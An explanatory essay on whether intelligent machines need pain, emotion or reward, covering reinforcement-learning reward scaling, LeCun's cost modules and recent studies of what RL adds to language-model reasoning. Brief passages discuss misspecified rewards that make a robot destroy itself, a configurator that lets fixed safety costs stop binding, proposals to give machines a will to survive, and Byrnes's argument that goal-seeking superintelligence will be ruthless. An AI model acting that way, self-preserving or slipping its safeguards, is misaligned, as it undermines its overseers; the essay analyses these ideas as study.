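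Pain also makes people rest an injured limb while it heals, but someone who never puts weight on a leg won't discover that it has recovered. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025) suggests that such caution may help turn an injury into chronic pain. The pain signal can also be badly calibrated. Cox and colleagues note that some mutations make the SCN9A channel too active, and people with these mutations get attacks of severe burning pain from mild warmth or moderate exercise.

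An engineer can divide the functions of pain among separate parts. A robot arm detects a collision when a joint meets more resistance than its movement should produce, and identifying that joint locates the problem. A fixed rule then stops the motor at once, like a reflex. During training, a penalty makes the movements that led to the collision less likely, as learning from pain would.

*Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* describes simulated learners with a built-in tendency to withdraw from danger, similar to fear. They learned more safely than learners without it but collected rewards less efficiently. The simulations suggested a compromise in which the tendency is strong while the learner is unsure what will happen and weakens as the learner becomes more certain. A warehouse robot could use the same arrangement and be cautious only in aisles it hasn't driven down before.

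An intelligent system with a body therefore needs some way to detect damage and some reason to give it priority. The boy who walked on coals didn't lack intelligence, and a robot without a damage signal could be just as intelligent and still not last long. A program with no body has less use for this kind of signal, although it may still need something to mark its mistakes.

### A penalty need not be a negative number

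In a task that never ends, a designer can remove the minus sign from every penalty without changing what the system should do. The minus sign is therefore not a good reason to think of a penalty as a small dose of pain.

Suppose the designer adds the same number, $c$, to the reward at every step. The new return is

$$G'_t = (r_{t+1} + c) + \gamma (r_{t+2} + c) + \gamma^2 (r_{t+3} + c) + \dots$$

Collecting the $c$ terms gives

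$$G'_t = G_t + c\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = G_t + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

With $c = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the extra amount is 10 / 0.1 = 100. Every situation becomes worth 100 more, whatever the system does, so the ranking of its options stays the same.

A warehouse robot that works forever might score −1 at every step when it drives carefully, because it is slow, and −5 when it drives carelessly, because it keeps hitting shelves.

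| Way of driving | Reward per step | Value | Reward per step, plus 10 | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | −1 | −10 | 9 | 90 |
| Careless | −5 | −50 | 5 | 50 |

Careful driving is better by 40 in both versions. In the second, the robot gets +5 for crashing into shelves but should still avoid them because it could get +9 instead.

The change can affect how the robot learns, but the best policy stays the same. The effect on learning shows up if the robot starts with an estimate of 0 for every action. In the first version, whatever it tries turns out worse than estimated, which pushes it to try something else. In the second, its first attempt turns out better than estimated, and it may stick with careless driving unless something makes it explore.

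This stops being true when the robot's actions can end the task. For example, the robot might be in an overheated room where each step scores −1. It can leave in two steps, which ends the task and stops any further rewards. Leaving is worth −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 and staying forever is worth −10, so the robot should leave. Adding 10 to every reward makes leaving worth 9 + 8.1 = 17.1 and staying worth 90, so the robot should now stay.

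The reason is that a task lasting $T$ steps collects the bonus only $T$ times. It gains

$$c \times \frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 19 for the two steps to the door and 100 for staying forever. The designer could repair this by continuing to award 10 at every step after the robot has left. Leaving would then be worth 98.1, and it would again beat staying.

The same effect can make a robot destroy itself. Suppose a designer gives a delivery robot −1 for every step, so that it hurries, and −3 for falling down the stairs, which ends the run. If the delivery is five steps away and earns no extra reward, finishing it is worth about −4.1 after discounting. Throwing itself down the stairs is worth −3, so the robot does better by falling. Zero matters in a task that can end because it is the reward the system gets for stopping.

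### Does a penalised system suffer?

Whether a reward is negative depends on the scale the designer chose, so a minus sign alone doesn't show whether the warehouse robot feels anything. A programmer could add 10 to every reward, and the robot would swerve away from shelves exactly as before. If negative rewards were suffering, that change would relieve the robot, which is hard to believe.

Prediction error isn't pain either, though it is a better candidate because shifting the reward scale doesn't affect it once the robot has learned the new values. The error is the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, minus the value of the present one. In the example, these go up by 10, 90 and 100, so the error stays the same. But someone who expects $10 and gets $9 has a negative error and feels no pain, and an injection hurts even when the patient knows exactly how it will feel.

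None of this shows that a penalised system can't suffer. Roger suffered in the ice water even though he rated its unpleasantness on a scale from 0 to 10, which has no negative numbers. If a machine could suffer, its suffering would presumably depend on what the penalty did inside it, such as whether the penalty took over the machine's attention and whether the machine could set it aside.

A robot arm that detects a collision, reports which joint was hit and pulls away has done everything Ana did with the bowl, except that it may not mind. Lobotomy patients could also feel a painful stimulus, describe it and pull away, yet they said it didn't trouble them, so the robot's behaviour doesn't show whether it minds. We can ask a patient whether pain troubles them and usually believe the answer. It is much less clear whether we could trust the answer of a machine that has learned to talk from human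 writing.

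## What work does emotion do in thinking, and can something else do it?

In a robot, a collision detector, a fixed reflex and a penalty during training can share the work of pain. The work of emotion looks harder to split up, because emotion changes what a person thinks about as well as what they do. Researchers have proposed four main jobs for emotion: interrupting a task when something more urgent comes up, keeping most considerations out of mind, switching between ways of thinking, and giving an early assessment of whether things are going well.

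### Interrupting one task for another

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that human thinking is bound up with emotion and serves many motives at once, while computer programs had no emotions and only one purpose. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, responded in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He treated the mind as a processor that can do only a few things at a time, and asked how it could serve many needs.

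Much of the work of managing goals involves no emotion. The processor can put its goals in a queue, or build several conditions into one goal. For example, a gentleman's dinner must end his hunger and also be cooked, legally obtained and eaten with a knife and fork. The processor also needs rules for stopping. It can stop when it reaches the goal, when the result is good enough, when time runs out or when every method it knows has failed. Simon calls the last two rules "impatience" and "discouragement", but a programmer can write either in a line of code.

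A queue fails when something can't wait. On Ana's walk to dinner, it would have her deal with the dog only after the noodles. Simon therefore adds a second process that watches for urgent matters and can interrupt the current task. Sudden noises and movements, bodily needs that have passed a threshold, and alarming memories all trigger it. Simon identifies this interrupt mechanism with emotion.

The theory explains why practice makes people calmer. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to deal with the road, while an experienced cyclist has one routine that covers both talking and balancing. It also explains how emotion can do harm. If the alarm keeps going off, it also interrupts the person's response to the danger, so they never deal with it.

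Ordinary computers already have interrupts. When someone presses a key, the processor sets aside its current work, records the key and goes back to what it was doing. A robot could handle a low battery the same way if its designer sets the threshold sensibly. If the nearest charger may be an hour away, the robot has to stop work while it still has more than an hour of charge.

An alarm that recognises danger in general is harder to build. It must be faster than careful thought, so it will make mistakes that careful thought would avoid. Sloman and Croucher argued in *Why robots will have emotions* (1981) that emotions arise from interactions in which a new motive disturbs the processes that serve existing ones.

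Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, rejects many readers' interpretation of the earlier work as claiming that intelligence requires emotions. A robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs mechanisms that can interrupt it. Those mechanisms make emotional states possible, but the robot doesn't need those states. Similarly, an office needs a fire alarm, which burnt toast may set off, but it doesn't need the resulting evacuation.

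Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) place both theories in a tradition that goes back to the philosopher John Dewey and links emotions to conflicts between goals. But Simon uses the word "emotion" for the interrupt mechanism, and Sloman uses it for the disturbance that such a mechanism can cause. Largely because of this difference in usage, emotion is essential in Simon's theory and a side effect in Sloman's, even though the two could agree on how to build the robot.

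### Deciding what to ignore

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed a different role for emotion in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987). Anyone making a decision knows an enormous number of facts, nearly all of them irrelevant. Checking each one for relevance would take too long, and logic doesn't determine which to check first. He argued that an emotion solves this problem by temporarily limiting what a person notices, what they infer from it and which options they consider. Ana, for example, doesn't think about the colour of the gate while she is facing the dog.

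The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem in 1984 with a story about a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. Its designers have taught it to ignore irrelevant consequences of its actions. The bomb explodes while the robot is still outside the room, identifying thousands of irrelevant consequences so that it can ignore them.

AI researchers have found substitutes that don't involve emotion. Chess programs skip lines of play once they have established that those lines can't affect the choice of move. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a neural network to suggest a few moves worth examining. Language models learn during pretraining how much weight to give each earlier part of a text when predicting what comes next.

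Language models are a less clear case than chess programs, because they learn from text that people wrote. People mostly write about what interests, worries or pleases them, so a model that learns to predict their writing may pick up a sense of relevance that emotions helped to form. That sense of relevance would still be a substitute for emotion, since the model needn't have emotions itself, but it wouldn't show that a mind could learn what matters if nobody had ever had emotions.

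### Switching between ways of thinking

Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, argued that emotions are ways of thinking, not something added to it. In *The Emotion Machine* (2006), he describes the mind as a large collection of resources, such as ways of planning, remembering and comparing. Each emotional state switches some of them on and others off. Anger, for example, replaces caution and long-term planning with speed and a readiness to fight. In Minsky's model, "Critics" detect the kind of problem the thinker faces, and "Selectors" switch on a way of thinking that suits it.

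Part of this is easy to imitate. A programmer could tell a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software) to reread the instructions after three failed tests, and to try a simpler version of the problem after six. These rules only require counting failures. They don't help when the tests pass but the program does something nobody wanted, because the agent would first have to notice that something was wrong.

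An agent needs some estimate of how well things are going to ignore the right things and switch at the right moment. It also needs one to decide when a danger should interrupt a task, because it has to weigh the danger against the task.

### Judging early whether things are going well

In *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 podcast interview, the OpenAI co-founder proposed that emotion supplies this estimate. He recalled a patient who took hours to choose his socks after brain damage removed his emotions, which is the popular version of Elliot's story. When Patel asked what the machine-learning equivalent of emotion would be, Sutskever answered "some kind of a value function thing".

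His reason concerns how AI companies train models to solve long problems. In the simplest method, the model works through thousands of steps and produces a solution, which a program then grades. That grade is the training signal for every step, so the model learns nothing until it has finished. People often know much sooner how they are doing. A chess player who carelessly loses a piece knows the move was bad before the game ends.

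A value function can provide that early signal through the *temporal-difference error*, the kind of prediction error that appeared in the discussion of pain:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V$ is the estimated value of a situation. Suppose a coding agent has a task of 1,000 steps. It scores 1 if the finished program works and 0 if it doesn't, with no reward along the way and no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). The value of a situation is then the chance of success from there.

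The agent starts with an estimated chance of 0.6. At step 100 it decides to store appointment times without time zones, a flaw that will probably ruin the program, and the estimate falls to 0.2. The error is

$$\delta = 0 + 1 \times 0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$$

The agent gets this signal 900 steps before the final result and can use it to make the same decision less likely in future, or to undo the decision now.

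Now suppose that the agent repairs the flaw at step 150 and the program works in the end.

| Step | What happens | Chance of success afterwards | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | The agent leaves out the time zones | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 150 | It repairs the flaw | 0.7 | +0.5 |
| 1,000 | The program passes its final test | 1 | +0.3 |

The errors add up to 0.4, which is the final score of 1 minus the 0.6 expected at the start. They always add up this way when $\gamma = 1$ and the only reward comes at the end, because every estimate after the first is added once and subtracted once. The value function therefore divides the credit among the steps that earned it without changing the total. A method that uses only the final score would give all 1,000 steps the same +0.4, including the mistake at step 100.

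Over many attempts, the simpler method would still work. Attempts that left out time zones would fail more often, so the agent would gradually stop leaving them out. Sutskever told Patel that anything a value function makes possible can also be done without one, "just more slowly". If emotion works like a value function, a system without either could still learn. But a method that needs thousands of failures would not help someone who, like Elliot, is choosing a business partner with his savings at stake.

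Sutskever suggests that human emotions *modulate* a value function in a way that evolution has fixed, which is a weaker claim than that they are value functions. He thinks they are useful in a very wide range of situations, including modern ones, because they are fairly simple. Hunger is his counterexample, since it guides people badly when food is plentiful. He thinks a model might pick up something similar to human emotions from pretraining.

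A single number also leaves out much of what emotions do. Fear and disappointment both lower a person's estimate of how things will go, but fear makes people look for a way out, while disappointment makes them give up or lower their hopes. A system with only a value function could detect that its prospects had worsened, but it would need something else to identify the kind of problem it faced.

### A fixed cost and a learned critic

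*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a machine that combines a world model with several sources of value. An *actor* proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts their results, and a *cost module* scores the predictions. The actor revises its plan to lower the cost, carries out the first action or two, and starts again.

The cost stands for the machine's "discomfort". One of its two parts, the *intrinsic cost*, measures how bad the current situation is. The designers fix it in advance, and for a robot it might cover damage, overheating and a low battery. LeCun suggests that it could also include social drives, such as finding people's pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) adds violations of built-in rules of behaviour.

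The other part, the *critic*, learns to predict future intrinsic costs. The machine stores each situation in memory together with its intrinsic cost. In the simplest version, the critic looks up an old situation $s_t$ and the intrinsic cost $k$ steps later, and adjusts itself to shrink the squared difference between that cost and its prediction:

$$\left(IC(s_{t+k}) - TC(s_t)\right)^2$$

$IC$ is the intrinsic cost and $TC$, the "trainable cost", is the critic's prediction. For example, if a robot falls down the stairs, its intrinsic cost rises only when it hits the steps. After a few falls, the critic will predict a high cost while the robot is still at the top.

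LeCun suggests that states such as pain and hunger in people and animals come from brain structures that resemble the intrinsic cost module, and that fear and elation come from anticipating outcomes, as the critic does. He concludes that machines of this kind "will inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions". He calls the comparison with brains speculative and declines to guess whether such a machine could be conscious.

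This is compatible with Zador and LeCun's essay arguing that AI systems would have no drive to dominate, because the designers decide what goes into the intrinsic cost. But it leaves Byrnes's question about the Judge unanswered, since writing code that recognises human pain is much harder than putting "finds human pain unpleasant" on a list.

"Inevitably" is too strong unless "emotion" is defined very broadly. A navigation app also predicts delays and picks the fastest route, but few people would say it has emotions. Adolphs's list includes further features, such as the state taking priority over other tasks and outlasting its cause.

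Another part of LeCun's design, the *configurator*, could do the jobs that de Sousa and Minsky gave to emotion. It controls what the machine attends to, sets up the other parts for the task at hand and adjusts how much each cost counts. However, LeCun describes it as the most mysterious part of the proposal and doesn't specify how it would choose a series of subgoals. He explains in some detail how a machine could judge outcomes, but says much less about how it would decide what to think about.

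The configurator also weakens one of the design's safeguards. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be unchangeable so that the machine's behaviour can't drift. But the total cost is a weighted sum, and the configurator sets the weights. Suppose a robot can take the stairs, with a battery cost of 1 and a damage cost of 6, or a long ramp, with a battery cost of 3 and no damage. With equal weights, the robot takes the ramp, because its total is 3 and the stairs' total is 7. If the configurator cuts the weight on damage to a tenth, the stairs' total falls to 1.6 and the robot takes them, although the battery and damage costs themselves haven't changed.

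$$\text{stairs} = 1 + 6w \qquad \text{ramp} = 3$$

When the weight on damage, $w$, is 1, the stairs have a cost of 7 and the robot takes the ramp. If the configurator lowers $w$ to 0.2, the cost of the stairs falls to 2.2 and the robot takes them, although its measure of damage hasn't changed. A person in a hurry makes the same kind of trade, so this flexibility is useful, but it means that the robot's behaviour can change even when the way it measures each cost is fixed.

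### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) point out that people who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals rarely ask whose goals they are. A living thing has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and much else within the range it can survive, a process called *homeostasis*. Man and Damasio propose robots with a similar need, perhaps with soft bodies that can sense their own condition. They argue that such machines would have an equivalent of feeling and would cope better with a changing world.

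Hawkins would leave the will to survive out of a machine, partly for safety, while Man and Damasio would put it in, partly to make the machine more capable. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested a small version of the latter idea in *Need is All You Need*, using a neural network that identifies handwritten digits.

The network's "body" is a single number, its learning rate, which sets how much it changes after each example. The digits 5 to 9 can raise the rate and the digits 0 to 4 can lower it. After every 100 images, the network has a chance to accept or refuse the effect of the digit it has just identified:

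1. It works out from its own answer whether the digit would raise or lower the rate.
2. It simulates training on the last 100 or so images at the changed rate, and again at the present rate.
3. It accepts the digit if the changed rate gives better accuracy.

The researchers then made the labels unreliable by occasionally swapping those of two digits, so that every picture of a 0 counted as a "nine" and every picture of a 9 as a "zero". They compared the network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate changed at random, and ran each version 20 times.

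In a stable world, the network with a constant learning rate did best, and the "needy" network was slightly worse. With 500 swaps in each pass through the images, or about one every 100 images, the constant network did little better than guessing, while the needy network kept improving. The needy network also did best on average when stable periods alternated with periods of frequent swaps. It raised its learning rate quickly when frequent swaps began, but was slow to lower it afterwards. Results were similar with pictures of clothes.

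A network that can adjust its own learning has an advantage when the rules keep changing. It's less clear that vulnerability contributes to this advantage. Man and colleagues describe a network that is harmed by its mistakes, because misreading a digit means misjudging its effect. But in their pseudocode, the effect depends on the network's answer, even when that answer is wrong. A network that misreads a 3 as an 8 and accepts it gets the increase meant for an 8 instead of the decrease meant for a 3.

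The benefit may therefore come from trying out a new learning rate on recent images before adopting it, which neither comparison network did. A network could do that without needing anything from the digits. Man and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with ADAM, a standard way of adjusting learning automatically. The experiment supports giving a machine some way to notice that its knowledge has gone out of date, but it doesn't yet support giving it a stake in its own survival.

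### What current systems lack

AI systems have used learned critics for years. AlphaGo, for example, had a second network that estimated who was winning. For language models, one counterpart is a reward model that scores every step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one for mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), using about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. When they used it to choose among many attempted solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

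The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model, released in January 2025, without a critic, by comparing groups of finished answers to the same question. Patel suggested to Sutskever that one reason to do without a critic is that half-finished solutions vary so much that it may be hard to learn what each is worth. An agent may also start with a wrong idea and recover. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning, and said he expected value functions to become useful. R1's success supports his concession that a model can learn to reason without one.

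Sutskever also described to Patel a failure that looks like poor judgement. A user asks a coding model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first, and it can keep alternating between the two. Sutskever found this hard to reconcile with the same models' high scores on difficult tests.

Missing emotion might explain this failure. A programmer who had to fix the same bug twice would get frustrated enough to try something else. Minsky might say that the model lacks a Critic that recognises when it is going in circles.

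But the coding model only partly resembles people who have lost emotion. Like the model, patients with ventromedial damage repeated their mistakes, going back to the bad decks in the Iowa game. Elliot, however, couldn't settle on anything at work, whereas the model commits to each fix at once. And a simple record of the fixes that had already failed might be enough to break the model's loop without emotion.

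Sutskever's own explanations were more ordinary. He suggested that reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded. He also suspected that companies choose training tasks that resemble the tests, and that models generalise poorly from them. He considered poor generalisation a more fundamental problem than the lack of value functions.

To test whether missing emotion causes such failures, someone would have to add a mechanism that does one of emotion's jobs, change nothing else, and see whether the model stops repeating the same steps without making progress. Without such a test, the connection is only an analogy.

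### When is a substitute an emotion?

Suppose an engineer builds a delivery robot with a state that does everything fear does for Ana. It interrupts the delivery, fixes the robot's attention on the dog, prevents lengthy planning, lowers the robot's estimate of success, and fades slowly once the dog has gone. Is the robot afraid?

One reason to think something else can do emotion's work is that we usually classify such processes by what they do. A pocket calculator really adds, although it works nothing like a child counting on her fingers. If scientists found an animal whose fear depended on unfamiliar chemicals, they would still call it fear. Simon, Minsky and LeCun all reason this way, and it lets researchers study emotion in animals and machines without first settling what those animals and machines feel.

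There are also good reasons to deny that the robot has emotions. LeDoux came to reserve the word "emotion" for a conscious experience, and we have no evidence that the robot has one. Man and Damasio would ask whether anything is at stake for the robot itself. If it is only protecting the company's parcels, its alarm may be like a smoke detector's, with nothing at stake for the device.

Sloman argues that people who claim intelligence requires emotion sometimes count every goal and preference as an emotion. The claim is then true but trivial, since nobody doubts that an agent needs some preference in order to choose. If "emotion" instead means the kind of disturbance that makes people behave emotionally, Sloman thinks the claim is false, because such disturbances often interfere with sensible decisions. He also faults Damasio's argument from brain damage, because intelligence and emotion may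 rely on some of the same machinery, so damage could impair both even if intelligence doesn't require emotion.

Since "emotion" here means the function, the robot's state should count as fear. Whether the robot *feels* afraid is a separate question. But the state counts as fear only because it does all the jobs together. If the engineer instead gave the robot a battery alarm, a time limit, a list of things to ignore and a critic, each working separately, every part would do some of emotion's work but none would be an emotion.

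The robot made of separate parts might cope well in a warehouse, where its designers can anticipate most of what could go wrong. Ana's fear has an advantage in the street because it changes her attention, plans and movements at the same time when a dog appears, and nobody had to work out in advance how those changes should fit together. An engineer who wanted the robot's parts to work together that well would have to connect them, and with enough connections the robot would have something like fear.

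## Can a system learn to reason without reward?

Language models do much of their learning without reward. During pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. If prediction alone produced good reasoning, that would be strong evidence that intelligence is the ability to model the world. But after pretraining, most AI companies add reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, and researchers disagree about how much this second stage contributes to reasoning.

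### Learning from text and learning from reward

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every possible next token a probability, and pretraining lowers the *prediction loss*:

$$L = -\log p(\text{next token})$$

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Ana's noodles were too hot". After the first four words, the model gives "hot" a probability of 0.2, so its loss is −log 0.2 = 1.61. Training adjusts the model to make "hot" more likely in that position. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69, and at 1 it would be zero.

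In reinforcement learning there is no text to copy. The model writes its own answer, and a program gives it a reward $r$, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then follows the *policy gradient*, the direction of change that raises the expected reward fastest:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r\,\nabla \log p(\text{answer})\,\right]$$

When $r$ is 1, training makes the model's answer more likely, just as pretraining does with sentences people wrote. When $r$ is 0, nothing changes. But most methods also make wrong answers less likely. GRPO, a popular method, has the model attempt the same problem several times and subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all four fail, each counts as 0 and the model learns nothing from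 the problem.

Prediction raises the score of an unlikely correct action much more than reward does. Suppose a character in a text game has a locked chest, a key that has stopped working and a hammer that would open it. A model gives each tool a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. The table shows how strongly each method raises the hammer's score when the hammer has probability $p$. The increase is proportional to $1 - p$ for prediction and, on average, to $p(1 - p)$ for reward.

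| Present probability of using the hammer | Push from a text in which someone uses it | Average push from trying it for reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Training a model to predict the right move corrects it most when it had given that move a low probability. Training by reward hardly corrects it in that case, because the model almost never makes the move and so is almost never rewarded for it.

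### Choosing the next thought

In 2021 Byrnes argued that a tool that learned only by prediction would have limited abilities. Reward isn't needed when an answer simply comes to mind, as Byrnes thought happened with GPT-3. But harder questions require a thinker to break the problem down, brainstorm and give up on dead ends. Byrnes argued that people learn when to do these things because thoughts compete, and the one expected to bring more reward wins.

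Accuracy can't determine which action or thought to choose, according to Byrnes, because some predictions make themselves true. If the prediction "I will move my arm" is connected to the arm muscles, the arm moves and the prediction is correct, but "I will keep my arm still" would have been just as correct. The same applies to "I will split this problem into parts" and "I will keep staring at it". Each comes true if the thinker acts on it, but perhaps only one leads to a solution.

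This is a strong argument about a mind that learns only from its own experience. It is weaker for a language model, because during pretraining the model predicts someone else's next step. If a mathematician abandons a proof when the model predicted that she would continue, training corrects the model. Her decision to give up may have depended on years of frustration and success, but the model can learn to imitate it without experiencing either.

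Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested this with the chest, the key and the hammer. They trained small language models on 9 million games played by a simple program. A key normally works 80% of the time, but some locks have changed and will open only with the hammer. If a fraction $\nu$ of locks have changed, the probability that this is one of them after $k$ failures is

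$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

With $\nu = 0.05$, the probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The program that played the games switched to the hammer with exactly these probabilities. Models trained only to predict its moves assigned the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. They had learned without reward how much evidence it takes to give up on the key.

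Reward then improved the models' decisions. With these odds, the best policy is to try the key twice and then use the hammer. Once trained with reinforcement learning, the models gave the hammer a 10% probability after one failed try with the key and 77% after two.

A system can learn when to give up without reward if it has a good example to copy. Here the researchers had written the good habits into the program that played the games. When they limited timely switching to at most one in 232 of the relevant decisions, the system did not learn it in any of 90 training runs. Reinforcement learning made the hammer even less likely, because the key usually worked. A longer run could succeed. The best predictor of success was the number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt would switch and win. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning to switch.

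### Two sources of competence

In February 2026, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes gave imitation a much larger role. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) An AI that founds a company or invents a new science can't do it by choosing actions at random, so something has to explain how it finds the right ones. Byrnes sees only two explanations that work:

- **Imitation.** The system predicts what a skilled person would do and does that.
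- **Consequentialism.** The system has desires about the future and searches for actions that would fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms both work this way.

Byrnes thinks language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation. On this view, they can't go far beyond human knowledge, and any AI that does will have to rely on consequentialism. Byrnes expects this to make it ruthless.

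In the comments, Byrnes imagined millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a similar position invented language, mathematics and industry with no outside help. Byrnes thinks today's language models couldn't do the same. They would have to keep changing their own weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and they would need some way to select which new ideas to keep. Their mistakes would build up if they kept whatever seemed right, but if they kept what worked, that test would gradually replace pretraining as the source of their abilities.

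One commenter objected that people invent things, so a good enough imitation of people would too. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. But he said it can't imitate the learning in between well enough to create a new field.

Another commenter doubted that imitation and the pursuit of goals are the only two sources, because people also constantly learn from observations that surprise them. That seems right about knowledge, but a surprise only improves a person's model of the world. They still need some way to choose what to do, so Byrnes's division is more convincing as a claim about action.

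### What reinforcement learning adds

Byrnes supports the claim about language models with three papers from 2025. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ at each attempt,

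$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will probably fail on a single try, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, with 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems before reinforcement learning than after it. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 very hard problems, they found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but makes some of those solutions harder to find.

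Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the same improvement with no training at all. Their method, power sampling, favours whole answers that the model already considers likely. It raises each answer's probability to a power, in this case the fourth:

$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{answer}) \propto p(\text{answer})^4$$

Suppose a model gives one solution a probability of 40% and three others 20% each. This change raises the first solution's probability to 84%. Nobody can list every possible answer to a real problem, so the method repeatedly rewrites part of a draft and tends to keep the more likely version. The table gives scores on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and HumanEval, a programming test.

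| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, so the programming comparison is a little unfair. On mathematics, though, power sampling produced most of the same gain. But it generates roughly nine times as much text, and it should fail whenever a model's most likely answer is wrong.

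The third paper, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), looked at what happens inside the models. The researchers built hybrids, each pairing an original model, which wrote the text, with a version trained to reason. Wherever the reasoning version would have chosen a different next token, the researchers used its internal activity to identify the kind of step it was taking, such as checking a result or backtracking, and nudged the original model to take the same kind of step. When the reasoning version had learned by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the difference in performance between the two models, even though the nudges affected only around 5–12% of tokens. When it had learned by copying a stronger model's reasoning, they recovered about 11%.

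Byrnes cites this as evidence that reinforcement learning adds little. But it also supports Byrnes's 2021 argument that reward teaches a thinker *when* to use a method. Knowing when is a large part of reasoning. Elliot could think of as many solutions as anyone else but couldn't choose between them.

Karan and Du's result is harder to reconcile with the 2021 argument. Power sampling selects among lines of thought by how probable they are under the model, instead of by reward. So reasoning may need some kind of selection, but one that doesn't have to depend on reward. However, the model learned these probabilities from text written by people who had rewards of their own.

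### New methods from familiar steps

Research in 2026 has supported both sides. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the models they were trained from. When answers had a tight length limit, most of the change came from whether a model finished in time. When there was enough room, the trained models mainly solved the same kinds of problem more reliably. Problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting those that only the original model could solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved each within 64 attempts.

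In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) describe a small model that does seem to have learned something new from reward. They pretrained it on puzzles that involve replacing strings of symbols one step at a time, then rewarded it for reaching the right final symbol. The hard puzzles were too long to solve step by step within the length limit. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the puzzles at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards it could solve such puzzles within 16 attempts, because it had learned valid shortcuts that combine several steps into one.

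The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. The model learned to use one shortcut that its training had never required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine test circuits.

They also trained a model only on its own successful attempts, which is what the policy gradient does when failures get zero reward. It improved faster at first but then stopped. A successful attempt can contain a bad step that happened to do no harm, and this method trains the model to repeat that step along with the good ones. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same puzzle, so it makes steps that often appear in the failures less likely.

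A simple calculation shows how both sets of results could be true. Suppose a solution needs five steps, and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will produce the whole solution about once in 100,000 attempts, so 1,024 attempts will almost certainly miss it. If training on easier problems first raises its accuracy to 80% per step, it will produce the whole solution in about 33% of attempts. Training would then have given the model a solution it almost never reached before, by improving steps it could already sometimes do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that reinforcement learning builds new abilities out of smaller tasks a model can already do.

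The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to depend on the model's earlier training. All of Yang's models had learned to reason at length before the reinforcement learning that Yang studied. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning broadens the range of problems a model can solve in 32 attempts if it comes straight after pretraining, but only makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve if it follows training on worked solutions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable in 256 attempts while others stopped being solvable, so the total can fall even when a model has learned to solve new problems.

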